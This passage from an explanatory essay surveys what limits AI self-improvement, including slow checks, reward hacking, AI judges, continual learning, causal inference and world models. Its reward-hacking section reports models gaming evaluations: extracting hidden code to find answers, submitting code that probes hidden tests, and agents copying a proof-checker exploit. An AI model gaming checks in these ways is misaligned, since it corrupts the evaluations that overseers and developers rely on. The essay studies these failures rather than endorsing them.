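Slow checks limit how fast a learner can improve. If designing a treatment takes a day and testing it takes a year, a machine that designs treatments a thousand times faster shortens the cycle from 366 days to just over 365. Ding and Wang argue more generally that a system can't improve itself faster than the slowest physical test it depends on.

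Running many tests at once helps only partly. A learner could make a million ten-year forecasts today and score them all in 2036, but it would then have a lot of data and only one chance to change its method and try again. The data would also be less informative than a million independent results, because one war or pandemic could make thousands of forecasts wrong together. The learner could practise on one-month forecasts instead, or on past events that its training text doesn't cover, but neither would prove that it was good at forecasting ten years ahead.

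### Reward hacking

Even a quick check can have loopholes. In reward hacking, a learner exploits them to raise its score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. For example, a model that has to write a working program might find the tests and write code that does nothing but pass them.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that cheating had spoiled its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

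METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if the cheating attempts counted as failures, which is its usual practice, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI provided, that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

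In July 2026, a group of AI agents apparently tried to find out how an evaluation was scoring them. Exact checks are also vulnerable if the checking software has a bug. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

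Errors in checking matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer but also passes a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of all answers is correct, the share of passing answers that is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If $f$ is 1% and half of all answers are correct, 99% of the answers that pass are correct. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, that share falls to 9%, so the learner would mostly be training on wrong answers. A system at the limit of its ability, where correct answers are rare, therefore needs a much better checker than a beginner does.

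Researchers disagree about how accurate the rewards need to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it cites another paper whose title calls noisy data "destructive" to this kind of training. The type of error probably matters, because random errors tend to average out over many attempts, whereas a learner that finds a consistent loophole can use it every time.

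### AI judges and learned rewards

Where no exact check exists, developers can train a reward model to predict human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, $r$, so that

$$\Pr(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The learner can then train on the model's scores without a person judging each answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this approach, with about 900 human comparisons, to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula.

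Developers increasingly use a general language model as the judge, often with a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single AI judges favoured answers for their length or position, and gave different verdicts when run again. It also cites a 2024 study in which a panel of smaller models did better than one large judge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a system that ignores an agent's own claim to have succeeded and requires the judge to reach the same verdict on every run. If a judge had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a failure on each run, independently of the other runs, requiring three passes would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The actual improvement is likely to be smaller, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

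AI systems can now do much of the work of writing rubrics as well:

- *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on rubrics written by human experts gave substantial improvements from modest amounts of data. Even the best model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks.
- *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found improvements with rubrics from GPT-5 and from Gemini, using 1,000 training examples in each case.
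- In *Writer-R1* (2026), three language models revised their writing with the help of machine-written rubrics. Their scores equalled those with human-curated rubrics in one case and were slightly higher in the other two, at 0.846 against 0.824 and 0.864 against 0.838.

These results suggest that AI can take over much of the work of judging. They are weaker evidence that it can replace human judgement, because a higher score on a rubric may not mean a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, separates two causes. The judge may pass an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may leave something out, so that a bad answer meets every criterion. A panel of judges can help with the judge's mistakes, but it can't supply a missing criterion. According to the study, a rubric can also become easier to exploit as the learner adapts to it.

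Some developers avoid the problem by staying with tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers did this partly because errors in a learned reward model could have swamped the useful signal. A program can't check creative writing or brainstorming, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) still calls reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

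### Open-ended learning

Researchers in open-ended learning want a system that keeps producing new challenges for itself, as evolution and human culture seem to do. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an early example. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, changes the courses at random and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It can also move a walker to a different course. Some walkers learned to cross courses that others, trained on those courses from the start, could not. In 2023 DeepMind applied the same general idea on a much larger scale to train its Adaptive Agent, using tasks generated by software.

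In both cases, people designed the space of possible tasks. POET can make a gap wider or a stump taller, but it will never generate a task that requires a walker to build a bridge. AlphaProof's practice problems are more varied, since they can be any statement in Lean, but each set of problems starts from one that a person chose.

A larger space of tasks creates a new problem, because most new tasks are pointless. A program could invent arithmetic problems forever without learning anything of value. Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2024 that a system is open-ended if its output stays both new and learnable to an observer. That definition doesn't specify who the observer is or what the observer cares about. OMNI, a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to pick out tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. The model learned what counts as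 interesting from text that people wrote.

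## Learning that continues after training

AlphaProof kept training while it worked on each Olympiad problem, but developers normally freeze a language model when they release it. The online essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that the model then keeps nothing a user explains to it, unless it writes notes for later conversations.

Continual learning is learning that continues during use without destroying what the system learned before. Developers have practical reasons for avoiding it. Millions of people share one set of parameters, so one user's false claim could affect everyone's answers. Conversations also rarely provide a reliable reward signal, and training on new material tends to damage old skills.

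Several prominent researchers doubt that larger models will fix this. According to the summary Dwarkesh Patel published with their interview, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton thinks language models can't learn on the job at any size, so they will need a new architecture. He also thinks an agent with that architecture won't need a separate training phase. Silver shares much of this view. The agent he and Sutton described in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* learns from a single stream of experience over months or years.

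Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before leaving, argues more narrowly that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails at something. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. Models can now do some of this within a session. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things, though this didn't change its parameters.

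### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task and then on another could wipe out what it had learned about the first. This happens because the tasks share parameters. Suppose a program with two parameters estimates the delivery charge for a parcel as $w_1$, plus $w_2$ if the delivery is express. The true charge is £2 for an ordinary parcel and £10 for an express one, so the right values are $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 8$.

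Both parameters start at 0, and the program trains first on express parcels alone. Its squared error is $(w_1+w_2-10)^2$. The slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent raises them equally until each is 5, and the estimate for express parcels is correct at £10. The program then trains on ordinary parcels alone, where the error is $(w_1-2)^2$. This moves only $w_1$, from 5 to 2. It now prices ordinary parcels correctly, but its estimate for express parcels has fallen from £10 to £7, although nothing in the training data indicated a lower price for them.

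The program had room for both tasks, but it forgot because the gradient for ordinary parcels contains no information about express ones. If training keeps alternating between the two, the error on express parcels halves with each round, and the parameters approach 2 and 8. Developers shuffle their pre-training data to avoid the same kind of forgetting. Another remedy, called replay, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. By 2022 such methods had made forgetting "no longer quite as catastrophic", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*.

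Replay requires somebody to keep the old data and pay to train on them again. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that DeepMind published in 2017, instead penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Both parameters matter equally for express parcels, so with a moderate penalty the second stage of training would minimise

$$(w_1-2)^2 + (w_1-5)^2 + (w_2-5)^2.$$

The result is $w_1 = 3.5$ and $w_2 = 5$, which makes both estimates wrong by £1.50. A larger penalty would make the express estimate more accurate and the ordinary estimate less accurate. AI Engineer's *continual learning* calls this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Suppressing change preserves what the system has already learned but can prevent it from learning something new. Engineers can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each task. That prevents forgetting, but the system keeps growing and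 needs a way to choose which parameters to use in each situation.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as lizards and guitars. They trained it on 600 pictures from each category, tested it on 100 others from each, and moved on to a new pair.

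The tasks were equally hard on average, so a network that could still learn should have done as well on the last as on the first. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. By then the network was getting almost no benefit from its depth. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because Dohare and colleagues never retested the network on old tasks.

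In their explanation, the network's weights grew large, its units (the artificial neurons) became less varied, and many units died. A typical unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If its input is negative for every picture, the slope of the error with respect to its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent never changes those weights and the unit stays dead.

Continual backpropagation, their remedy, keeps replacing the least useful units. It maintains a running score for each one,

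$$u \leftarrow \eta\,u + (1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.5 adds to its score in proportion to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while a dead unit adds nothing. At a replacement rate of one in 10,000, a layer of 500 units loses one every 20 updates. The replacement gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers. It is then safe from replacement for a while, to give it time to become useful. With this change, accuracy did not decline over the series.

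Dohare and colleagues also found that simpler measures, such as shrinking all the weights a little at each step and adding noise, prevented much of the loss of plasticity. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made it worse. Their image networks were tiny compared with modern language models, and it is uncertain whether models of that size lose plasticity in the same way. *What can grokking teach us about learning under non-stationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related effect called "primacy bias", in which a network's early training data make it generalise less well on later tasks.

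According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation can also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The *Nature* experiments don't establish that. Continual backpropagation replaces units that contribute little, whereas forgetting comes from changes to parameters that contribute a lot. The method wouldn't help the delivery program, because that program uses both its parameters.

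### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed expect continual learning to matter however large models become, because of what they call the big world hypothesis. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The world is far more complex than any learner, partly because it contains other people and machines.
2. A learner's knowledge is therefore always an approximation.
3. The best approximation depends on where the learner is and what it is doing.
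4. A learner that keeps adjusting will therefore do better than one that stops.

Suppose a weather forecaster can store only one number, in a place where it is 0° all winter and 20° all summer. The best fixed forecast is 10°, which is wrong by 10° every day. A forecaster that moves its number halfway to each day's reading will be within 0.2° a week after the season changes. Even though the seasons are the same every year, the forecaster benefits from continual learning because it is too small to represent a whole year. Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver made this point in a 2007 paper on tracking.

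A slightly larger forecaster, with two numbers and a calendar, could stop learning and make no errors. So the argument is strong only where much of what matters to a task exceeds the learner's capacity, and the hypothesis doesn't establish how often that is true of a model with a trillion parameters. The fourth step also doesn't specify what has to change. A frozen forecaster that could read a note with yesterday's temperature would do very well too.

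### OaK

Sutton's own design for a continual learner is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a skill with a stopping point, such as walking until you reach the door. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta research institute where Sutton works, gives his abstract. Every part of the agent learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent builds abstractions in five steps. For a kitchen robot they might be:

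1. Construct a feature, a property of the situation worth noticing, such as "the kettle is hot".
2. Set itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. Learn an option that solves the subproblem.
4. Learn a model of the option, which predicts where it will lead and how much reward it will bring on the way.
5. Plan with such models, for instance by putting "heat the kettle" before "pour the tea".

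The fourth step lets the robot plan without predicting each movement of its arm. An option model makes one prediction about the end result, so errors don't build up over hundreds of separate movements. Sutton wants such models to contain high-level knowledge. His example in a July 2026 talk was predicting whether accepting a job would make you happy, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He also said that defining subproblems should be left entirely to the agent. That would remove much of the human direction, though the main reward would still come from outside the agent.

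The separate step sizes affect how the agent generalises. If $w_2$ in the delivery program had a step size four times that of $w_1$, training on express parcels alone would have set $w_1$ to 2 and $w_2$ to 8, and the price of ordinary parcels would have been right before the program had trained on any. The right ratio is hard to find. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) showed on simple problems that a method Sutton invented in 1992 could improve the step sizes where Adam could not. The method in *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, 2026) instead learns how quickly each parameter should decay towards zero. It beat a fixed decay rate on tracking and on classifying a stream of data.

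Sutton admits nobody can build OaK yet and puts AGI perhaps 5, 10 or 20 years away. *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a set of notes on an earlier talk, lists reliable continual learning in deep networks and the generation of new features among the missing parts. Both gaps are serious because every component of OaK depends on continual learning, and without new features the other four steps soon have nothing to work on.

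In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that the lab's goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. That leaves 20 trillionths of a joule per parameter per second. Today's hardware typically uses more than that to fetch one 16-bit number from a processor's external memory, so either most parameters would have to be idle at any moment or the hardware would have to be very different.

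The lab's agents are supposed to learn without storing or replaying data, which rules out the most dependable remedy for forgetting. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, described the company at its launch as "still in its earliest stages". The lab seems to have released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration since.

### An assistant's first six months

Many engineers think a frozen model can manage without any of this if it has a good memory outside its parameters. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, puts both approaches in one formula:

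$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $s$ for what the surrounding software stores (such as notes and saved procedures), $e$ for new experience, and $U$ for the update method. When the model is frozen, only $s$ changes. The software puts the relevant parts of $s$ into the model's context, the text it reads before answering, and the model adapts to them. Adapting in this way is called in-context learning.

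Suppose a firm's accounts department starts using an AI assistant in January, and the staff correct it 20 times each working day, in about 50 words each time. By the end of June they have written about 125,000 words of corrections. Some current models can read all of that at once, but not six months of the firm's emails and invoices as well, so the software must search for the relevant ones or summarise them.

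Notes work well for a habit that somebody can put into words. If invoices to Danish customers need an order number, one correction is enough, and the staff can read the note and delete it when the rule changes. Training the rule into the assistant's parameters might take many examples, because gradient descent has low sample efficiency, and the assistant might start asking Swedish customers for order numbers too.

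Other habits are hard to write down. An experienced clerk may know which late payments deserve a phone call without being able to explain how. The evidence is spread over hundreds of cases, but a search might retrieve ten, and a summary contains only the patterns its writer noticed. Training could use all the cases, and the assistant would no longer have to read about them before each answer. But training might also make the assistant worse at something else, and if a new finance director changed the office's practices, nobody could simply delete the old habits.

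Periodic retraining is a compromise in which the assistant would use notes from day to day, and every few months its developer would train a new version on the accumulated record, mixed with older data. One technical obstacle is that developers normally reduce the step size almost to zero by the end of pre-training. To continue training later, they have to raise it again, which can disturb what the model has learned. Singh, Janson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Decay*, tested a step-size schedule designed for training with no fixed end. It did better than repeatedly raising and lowering the step size, for both image and language models. Retraining would still leave the assistant months behind on habits that nobody had written down. It also needs engineers to choose and prepare the data, the dependence on people that Javed objects to.

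### How well external memory works

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much frozen models gain from experience in six kinds of work. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

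The researchers ran each system with its memory and without, and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, its gain is 25%, because memory added 15 of the 60 points the system was missing. This measure separates learning from the skill a model already has.

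| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
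| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE and for GPT-5.4's notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did with the same model. More worryingly, even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. It gained almost nothing in three of the six kinds of work, including poker. Models often kept using an early conclusion after feedback showed that it was wrong, which supports Tworek's complaint.

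*Continual Learning Exam* uses newer models and longer assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, and later levels draw on earlier work. In one task, an engineer lists the bugs in an old chip design, patches them, and then writes a notice for customers. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

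These figures don't measure learning as directly as the gain does. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must satisfy them all to pass. An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 58% of levels. After one failure, it would also lose every later level of that task. So an agent that forgets and one that makes occasional mistakes could get similar results.

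### Changing the parameters of language models

Neither benchmark's results include a method that changes the parameters, so they can't show whether such a method would do better. Other studies have measured how much language models forget when further training changes their parameters. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, then retested it on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the parameters, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. With their own method, sparse memory finetuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

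Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. Training changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does, so most old knowledge stays intact. This is a large improvement, but an assistant has to learn repeatedly. If each batch of facts lowered the remaining score by 11%, only 31% of the original score would be left after ten batches.

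SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, is a model that learns to write its own training material. After reading a passage, it writes out its implications and trains on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage without looking back at it, compared with 33.5% for a model that trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

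A 2026 method by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues combines the two approaches. The model first reads a demonstration in its context, which lets it do a task it couldn't do before. It then trains to give the same answers without the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. That sequence is still much shorter than six months of work in an accounts department.

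In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Chan suggests that context might also help because training can make more targeted changes to the parameters if the model can identify its task from the context. She warns that agents that keep learning would be harder to evaluate and align, because many current techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. If every firm's assistant learned separately, a safety test before release would cover only the version they all started from.

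## Causes and new concepts

An assistant that never stopped learning could still draw the wrong conclusions from its data. Suppose the staff mostly phone customers who are short of cash and would pay late anyway. The accounts assistant might notice that customers who get a call pay later than the rest, conclude that the calls annoy them, and advise the staff to stop calling. More records of the same kind would make the assistant surer of the pattern but wouldn't reveal its cause.

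Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that this problem limits every system that learns only by observing. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is a customer to pay late, given that the staff phoned? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
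| Doing | How many customers will pay late if the staff phone everyone? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Imagining otherwise | This customer paid after a call. Would she have paid without one? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

The expression $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ instead of observing its value. The last expression is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ if $X$ had been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$. A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used for the levels below it, but not for those above.

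### Two lights

Imagine a box with two lights, each on half the time. They match 80% of the time, so an observer sees both on in 40% of cases, both off in 40%, only the left on in 10% and only the right on in 10%.

In one such box, the left light controls the right one, which copies it 80% of the time. If someone forces the left light on, the right one comes on with a probability of 0.8. In another box, the right light controls the left, so forcing the left light on has no effect on the right one, which still comes on half the time. The two boxes produce the same four percentages, so a billion observations couldn't distinguish them. A third box might contain a hidden timer that controls both lights and produces the same percentages.

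Moving from doing to imagining is just as hard. Suppose that half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing. Or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and prevent every other patient from recovering. We can't learn which is true from any trial of this kind. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the chance that she would have recovered without it is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

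*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that looks different at each level of the hierarchy. Patients who take it survive 43 percentage points more often than those who don't. But survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. The drug looked helpful because the doctors in the example had been choosing their patients well. Among untreated patients who survived, the drug would have killed about 90%, and among untreated patients who died, it would have saved only 2%.

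*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never settle every question about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level of the causal hierarchy (observations, interventions and counterfactuals) almost always leave some questions at the next level open.

With the right assumptions, a learner can do much better. Suppose the accounts staff are sure that being short of cash is the only thing that affects both who gets a call and who pays late. They can then use a formula that Pearl gives:

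$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Here $z$ is whether the customer is short of cash. Suppose half the customers are short of cash, and the staff phone 80% of those and 20% of the others. Of the customers short of cash, 70% pay late whether or not anyone phones, and of the others, 10% do. The records will show that 58% of customers who got a call paid late, compared with only 22% of those who didn't. The formula gives a late-payment rate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% with or without a call, so the calls make no difference.

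But the records can't show that cash is the only common cause. As Pearl points out, an estimate like this depends entirely on assumptions that the data can neither support nor refute. So a passive learner needs assumptions about what causes what, as well as a preference for some patterns over others.

### Learning causes by acting and reading

Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning, as most people then practised it, could not be the basis for human-level AI. But he accepts that a child learns the effects of its actions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn from the actions they take. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing. An agent that pressed the left light's switch 20 times would see the right light come on about 16 times if the left light controls it, and about 10 times if it doesn't. Pearl's argument therefore applies to learners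 that only watch, not to the agents that Sutton and Silver want to build. Neither agents nor people can rerun the past to find out what would have happened otherwise. People answer such questions from their understanding of how things work.

Language models learn mostly from text, which lies somewhere between watching and doing. A sentence such as "I switched on the left light and the right one stayed off" reports an experiment, even though the model is only trained to predict it as text. A model trained on reports of a thousand medical trials has much better evidence about drugs than one trained only on patients' records. Sceptics reply that the model only repeats what the experimenters found and would be no use with a new drug.

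In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner could learn from examples how to experiment, as well as the results. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, and varied the causal links from system to system. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. The learner only imitated records of the expert. D never affected E in those records, even indirectly.

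Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in new systems where D had the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and used it to get close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best during the experiments. It still had to experiment in each new system, because watching was not enough. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could also apply such a strategy to new cases after reading a few examples with explanations.

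This is a good answer to the claim that passive training can never prepare a system to find causes. However, the setting made the task easier, because the learner knew what the variables were, could change any of them, and had an expert to copy.

Language models have had mixed results on harder tests. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews a 2023 test, Corr2Cause, in which a model must work out which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. Seventeen models scored near chance. Extra training produced high scores, but these collapsed when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, so the models had not learned a general method.

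Newer tests give models information that they cannot have memorised. *METER* (2026) leaves out any question that models can answer without reading the accompanying text. It found that irrelevant details misled models when they looked for causes, and that their answers to questions about interventions and alternatives often departed from the text. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents investigate systems with randomly generated causes. The agents recovered the true structure better when they combined observation with experiments, and even strong agents struggled with experiments alone. They also tended to stop too early, though making them check their conclusions against the evidence helped.

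Guessing can be mistaken for knowledge on these tests. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), a program that drew causal links at random scored 23.6%, or 16.9% when the systems contained fewer links.

GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of causal learning, because the model had to find out what the controls did by trying them. But the controls' effects never varied, so one try could be enough to learn what a control did, whereas pressing a button once in the box with two lights would reveal very little. Language models evidently can learn new causes by acting, but they have not yet been shown to do so reliably when the effects are noisy.

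### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025, thinks that predicting text is the wrong foundation. In a remark that Transformer quotes, he said: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." One of his arguments is about the amount of information in vision. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerves at about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

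$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which is roughly as much as all the text in a large language model's training data. The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and so most of those bytes carry little new information. But it helps to explain how a child could learn so much about falling cups from so few words.

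LeCun wants machines to predict the effects of their actions with a world model, as MuZero and DreamerV3 do, mostly in games. He proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. In a video shot from a moving car, for example, the bend in the road is predictable, but a system that has to predict every pixel will spend much of its capacity on the unpredictable fluttering of leaves.

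A JEPA has two main parts. The encoder, $E$, turns an image or video into a list of numbers, and the predictor, $P$, uses the list for the present to estimate the list for the future. Training reduces the difference between that estimate and what the encoder produces when the future arrives:

$$\text{loss} = \big\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \big\rVert$$

where $x$ is the present scene, $a$ is the action and $y$ is the next scene. Because the encoder also learns, it can leave out the leaves if they only make prediction harder.

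The encoder could also leave out everything. If it produced a list of zeros for every scene, the predictor could always predict zeros and the loss would be zero. Engineers prevent this in several ways. Some engineers calculate the target with a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first. In *LeJEPA*, a 2025 paper, Randall Balestriero and LeCun instead required the lists for different scenes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

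The best-known test on a robot is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta described in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict summaries of hidden parts of the video. They then added a predictor for actions and trained that on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings.

To move an object, V-JEPA 2 compares its summary of the present scene with its summary of a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of movements in its model, picks the one that should end closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. The researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the object, and chose where to put the camera.

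In Pearl's terms, most of V-JEPA 2's training was seeing. The 62 hours of robot data also contained information about doing, because they recorded the commands each arm received and what happened next. This small amount was enough, which supports LeCun's view that a system can learn a good deal about the physical world by watching. But moving a cup takes a few seconds, so the result is weak evidence that the same approach would work for planning a journey or a scientific project.

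LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend the approach. According to Transformer, the company aims to build general world models that predict the effects of actions, perhaps including abstract ones such as entering a new market. It is unclear how much of its own research AMI Labs has published, and the robot results came from Meta. There is therefore more evidence for LeCun's criticism of language models than for his alternative.

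### The abstraction barrier

Even a good world model may need concepts that nobody has yet thought of. Genewein and colleagues discuss an idea that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from text, in which people have already divided the world into forces, cells, prices and so on. A model may become very good at combining those concepts without being able to form new ones from raw data. Lerchner goes further and argues that computation alone can never do this, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality.

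Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, with better instruments and many failed theories along the way. A fairer test would be to give the model a telescope and a laboratory and see whether it could make the next advance.

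Some evidence suggests that networks can form abstractions for themselves. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on small language models trained from scratch to continue abstract sequences. The models developed internal mechanisms for handling a rule separately from the symbols in it, and did so more strongly when the training data were more varied. Some models began with a shortcut based on simple statistics and later switched to the abstract method. However, their training data already consisted of symbols.

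In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University used something closer to raw data, training a network on video of moving objects and having it estimate how many variables it needed to describe the motion. For a double pendulum, one arm swinging from the end of another, the correct number is four, and the network estimated about 4.7. The researchers could roughly match two of its variables to the angles of the arms but couldn't interpret the others.

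This is hard to reconcile with Lerchner's strongest claim, unless a variable that a network finds in a video doesn't count as a concept. It doesn't refute the weaker claim, because Newton's concept of force applies to pendulums, planets and tides, whereas Chen's network found variables for one device at a time. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They suggest that learning through interaction might overcome it, and that large groups of AI systems could exceed human ability even if the barrier holds for each system.

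### Conjecture and criticism

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes a related argument from the philosophy of science. He follows Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at explanations and then try to find where they are wrong, rather than deriving theories from observations.

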